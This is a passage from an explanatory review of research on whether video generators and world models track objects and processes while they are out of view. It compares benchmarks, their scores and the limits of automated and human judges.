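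Comparing the retrained model with the original is just as important. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video generator on 1.5 million rendered clips. Human raters preferred its results to those of three other video-continuation models, but the comparison didn't include the original generator. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the lead to training alone, because the other models have different architectures. The test clips also came from the same 150 scene programs as the training clips.

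Testing the retrained predictor on another renderer and on real video shows whether the improvement transfers. *PISA Experiments* (2025) reports that training video generators on simulated falling objects improved their results on simulated and real video, though more on simulated video. The container-trained predictor has not been tested in a comparable way with real containers.

The training loss can't replace these tests, especially when the encoder is also learning. *OmniRAS* (2026), which further trains V-JEPA 2.1 on surgical video, notes that the loss can fall as the embeddings change, even if they become no more useful. Surprise scores can also be misleading during training. When Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA on video from children's head cameras, the usual surprise score and the score at the site of the violation agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% after 12,000 steps and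 89% at the end.

A predictor retrained to keep the ball in the box should also be tested for losses on other tasks. Xie and Alanwar didn't test any of their retrained models on action recognition or planning, so it isn't known whether the retraining made them worse at either.

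## Testing video generators on what happens out of sight

V-JEPA 2 produces embeddings that researchers have to interpret, but a video generator draws its answer as pictures. To test one, researchers give it a starting image, have it hide an object or turn the camera away, and check the object's state when it comes back into view. In a surprise test, a model only has to react to an outcome, whereas here it has to produce one. Shin, Hong, Park and Huang put the underlying question in the title of an August 2026 paper, *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?*

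Suppose a toy car is rolling across a floor when the camera turns away for two seconds. The generator can make three kinds of error:

| What the camera shows when it returns | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| The car has vanished or turned into a van | Existence or identity |
| The car is still where it was | Motion |
| The car has rolled through a solid wall | Physics |

*World Observer* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes another outcome, in which the generator moves the car along with the camera so that the car never leaves the frame. Nothing is hidden in such a video, so it can't be used to test how the generator handles hidden objects.

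### Pouring, burning and deflating out of view

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduces STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks about processes that should continue whether or not the camera shows them, such as water filling a glass or a match burning down. The researchers give ordinary generators a text prompt describing the process and an interruption, such as a piece of cardboard in front of the camera or the lights going out. For generators with camera controls, they specify a camera path, such as 30 steps to the right and 30 back.

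Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can analyse video, then answers yes-or-no questions about each generated video. It first checks that the process started and that the object was fully hidden, and videos that fail either check are excluded. It then judges whether the process advanced while hidden, whether the physics was plausible, and whether the scene stayed coherent. A video succeeds only if it passes all three. The table shows six of the nine generators that Ma and colleagues tested, all available by early 2026.

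| Generator | Process advanced | Plausible physics | Coherent scene | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 82.6% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| WAN 2.2 | 7.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 0.9% |
| Genie 3 (camera control) | 2.9% | 15.2% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera control) | 0.0% | 72.2% | 88.2% | 0.0% |
| GEN3C (camera control) | 0.0% | 30.6% | 82.4% | 0.0% |

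HY-WorldPlay has the highest coherence score because its scenes freeze, and a static scene is easy to keep coherent. Under the judge's instructions, a lack of change also doesn't count as a physics error. High scores for physics and coherence therefore mean little unless the process also advanced.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test without hiding anything. On average across Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in 84.6% of fully visible videos and 17.4% of interrupted ones, and overall success fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, since 12.4% is higher than either generator's score in the main results. Ma and colleagues conclude that the generators have learned how the processes should unfold but can't continue them out of sight. However, the interrupted version also has a more complicated prompt, so some of the drop might come from generators not following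 all of a long instruction. A prompt that moves the cardboard past the object without covering it would control for this.

When a camera-controlled generator did continue a process, it often ignored the camera instructions. In one video, the camera should have turned right but instead tilted up to follow a rocket taking off. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because much of the video with complex camera movement comes from rendered scenes in which nothing moves. A memory module didn't help in VMem, the only generator they examined that had one. VMem reproduced the first frame accurately, which is wrong if the scene should have changed.

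### Most videos never test the hidden state

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, which covers 9,600 videos from 23 generators. Each of its 25 scene families has four kinds of event, depending on whether an object moves and whether it changes in some other way. In one scene, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns.

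A language model that can process images first checks whether the target left the view and came back clearly enough to judge. Of the videos, 2,073 (22%) passed. The rate was 73.0% for GEN3C, which stores a 3D record of the scene, and 3.3% for Kling v2.6, which receives its camera instructions only as text. Kling scored well on what was visible, but the target rarely left the frame in its videos.

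Another language model then answers questions about the returned target, such as whether it is in the expected state. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the right answers, so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean that 62% of the returns were correct.

Lu and colleagues found that generators tend to resume a target in the state in which the camera left it, so the cat would still be on the floor. A larger generator did no better. They compared two sizes of a camera-controlled version of Wan 2.1, a generator from Alibaba:

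| | 1.3 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Videos with a return clear enough to judge | 13.8% | 18.2% |
| Position on return | 0.709 | 0.659 |
| State on return | 0.657 | 0.621 |

These figures don't show that the larger generator is worse. If each generator made 500 videos, as the counts for another generator suggest, the scores come from only about 70 and 90 videos, which may not show the same events. The larger generator may have brought back targets in harder cases. But two sizes of Wan 2.2 scored about the same, at 0.664 and 0.649, so there is no sign that size alone solves the problem.

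Objects that changed without moving, such as by folding or tipping over, were especially difficult. Adding such a change to an event lowered the state score by 0.068 on average, while adding a move raised it by 0.038. GEN3C scored 0.711 when objects moved and 0.559 when they changed in place. Lu and colleagues argue that a stored record of surfaces can't include a change that happened out of view, whereas a move gives the generator a new location to track. This explanation is incomplete, because the stored record doesn't include a hidden move either.

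### What a judge can tell from a return

Both benchmarks rely on language models as judges, which can evaluate only what the video shows. Suppose a person walks out of view at one metre per second and the camera turns back three seconds later. The person should be three metres farther on, but one metre would look just as natural. Choi and colleagues object that automated judges mainly assess whether a video looks plausible. They call a natural-looking but incorrect return an impostor.

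They instead measure the object's movement. One program finds the object in each frame and another estimates its distance from the camera, which together give its position in 3D. The score compares the distance and direction the object moved while out of view with those in a reference. Half of their 200 test sequences come from real panoramic video, which records every direction at once and so shows where the object went after it left the narrower view. The other half come from a driving simulator.

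This measurement can distinguish whether an object returns from whether it returns in the right place. Choi and colleagues built a generator that produces a panoramic view alongside the ordinary one. On the simulated sequences, the version without the panoramic view brought back more objects but placed them less accurately. It scored 0.674 for objects leaving and returning, compared with 0.580 for the full version, but only 0.387 for matching their true movement, compared with 0.531. The measurement depends on accurate distance estimates and can't score changes such as a glass filling up.

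Human raters don't completely solve the problem either. When Lu and colleagues had annotators compare pairs of videos, the automated state score contradicted the annotators' preference in only 8 of 136 pairs. But people who watch an object come back into view also can't see where it went while it was hidden.

On STEVO-Bench, Gemini agreed with a human annotator 79.5% of the time on whether a process had advanced, while annotators agreed with each other 74.7% of the time. But progress was rare, so always answering "no" would also produce frequent agreement. On a measure that weights "yes" and "no" cases equally, where guessing scores 0.5, agreement was 0.644 for Gemini and 0.623 between annotators, so even people often disagreed about whether a hidden process had advanced.

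### State that the software discards

Lin (2026) argues in *Persistent Computational State* that some failures come from the software that runs a video generator. An interactive generator may receive each camera movement as a separate request. Between requests, the software often deletes information the generator needs to continue the same world, including the state of its random-number generator. Different random numbers produce a different continuation, even from the same picture.

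Lin tested this on three generators with different kinds of memory. The software saved the necessary state, ran the generator elsewhere, restored the state and continued. In all three cases, the result was identical to that of an uninterrupted run. For Cosmos3, the saved state was just the last frame and the state of the random-number generator. Replacing only the random-number state changed the result, so the generators were using the restored state.

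State discarded between requests could explain why a room looks different when the camera returns in a later request, but it doesn't explain most of the benchmark failures. The ordinary generators in STEVO-Bench produce the process, the interruption and the return from one prompt in a single request. Choi and colleagues also used 77-frame sequences that fit into a single generation step, and the generators still made errors.

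Restoring the state also can't make a generator better than it would be without an interruption. A generator that freezes a rolling ball whenever the camera turns away will still do so after a perfect restore. Lin acknowledges this limit and claims only that software can return a saved world unchanged.

### What training on 1.5 million clips improved

Another objection to automated judges, from Zhang and colleagues, is that language models have gaps in their knowledge of basic physics. Their benchmark, WROP, uses human raters and has 300 questions from 150 scene programs. In each question, a generator receives 2.5 seconds of rendered video and a text prompt, and must show what happens next. Three of the six task families test whether objects persist behind screens or in containers. The other three test whether solid objects block, support and strike each other correctly.

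Some of the container tasks let a rater check where the hidden object went. In one, a ball sits under the front one of three identical cups on a turntable. After half a turn, that cup is at the back. In the video from PWM-WROP, Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned generator, the back cup is lifted to reveal the ball. In the video from Seedance 2.5, the front cup is lifted and the ball is there instead. The Seedance video looks natural on its own, but a rater who followed the cups can tell it is wrong.

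Twenty raters made 361 comparisons between 14 generators. Zhang and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings average 1,500.

| Generator | How it uses the input video | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Recreates the scene | 1,724 |
| MiniMax H3 | Recreates the scene | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues it | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Recreates the scene | 1,650 |
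| Grok Imagine | Continues it | 1,457 |
| Cosmos3 Super | Repaints its frames | 1,409 |
| MAGI-1 | Continues it | 1,248 |

PWM-WROP's lead over Grok Imagine means that raters would prefer PWM-WROP in about 78% of direct comparisons. Generators that repaint the input are at a disadvantage because their output covers the same period as the input, so it can't show what happens afterwards.

Fine-tuning on the 1.5 million clips appears to have helped more with hidden objects than with collisions. PWM-WROP ranked first when a moving screen covered stationary objects, and third for objects passing behind something and for objects in containers. It ranked second for falling objects, fifth for barriers and eighth for collisions. These ranks are uncertain because each family had only 36 to 96 comparisons, about 5 to 14 per generator.

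The ratings still can't show how much the fine-tuning helped, because they leave out the original generator, Cosmos3-Nano (Cosmos3 Super is a different model). The raters also chose the better video overall, considering the prompt and how natural the motion looked, so the ratings don't measure object permanence alone.

### Advancing unseen objects explicitly

A designer can also give the system a separate component that keeps hidden objects moving. *LiveWorld* (Duan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with virtual cameras called monitors. When the program detects a person or an animal, it places a monitor there. After the main camera turns away, a video generator continues the scene from the monitor's position, and the program converts the moving figure into 3D points. When the main camera returns, the generator draws the view from a stored background and the updated figure.

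Duan and colleagues tested LiveWorld on 400 sequences of about 16 seconds in which the camera repeatedly leaves and returns. A language model judged that LiveWorld showed the expected event 59.1% of the time when the camera first returned to its original viewpoint, compared with 20.1% for the best of three other generators. Without the component that updates figures while they are out of view, LiveWorld scored 18.5%.

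However, the monitors receive text describing what each figure will do, so the test measures whether LiveWorld can carry out a known event out of view, which is easier than inferring the event from earlier frames. LiveWorld did less well on WRBench, whose prompts don't give the final state. Its state score was 0.600, lower than that of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan, and it sometimes generated two copies of the target.

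### Why a correct return is not enough

LiveWorld's monitors also let researchers inspect an object's represented state while it is hidden. With most generators, the only evidence is how the object appears when it returns to view. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes the world from the video that records it and from the state that a model represents. A model that shows the world correctly at one moment may not have represented it correctly before then.

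Suppose a pendulum takes two seconds to swing across and back. The camera turns away when the pendulum is at its leftmost point, and the generator freezes the pendulum there until the camera returns.

| Camera returns after | Correct position | Frozen pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Centre | Left |
| 1 second | Right | Left |
| 2 seconds | Left | Left |

After two seconds, the frozen pendulum is in the right place, and if it then starts swinging again, the rest of the video is right too. The generator would get full marks on a test that used only that interval, even though it had the pendulum in the wrong position for almost the whole time.

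As in a surprise test, a model can also infer the outcome only at the end, for example by putting the cat on the bed because the prompt mentioned a jump. That may be good enough for a film, but a robot reaching for a hidden object needs the object's position before it reappears.

Returning the camera at several different times would make such shortcuts harder. With Lin's method, researchers could save one state just after the object disappears and start every continuation from it. *State World Models* (2026) pairs cases in which different hidden states require different outcomes and checks both together, so a generator that always draws the most common outcome gets at most one of the two right. With both approaches, researchers still infer the hidden state from what the generator eventually draws, whereas the belief probe examines a model's prediction while the object is out of sight.
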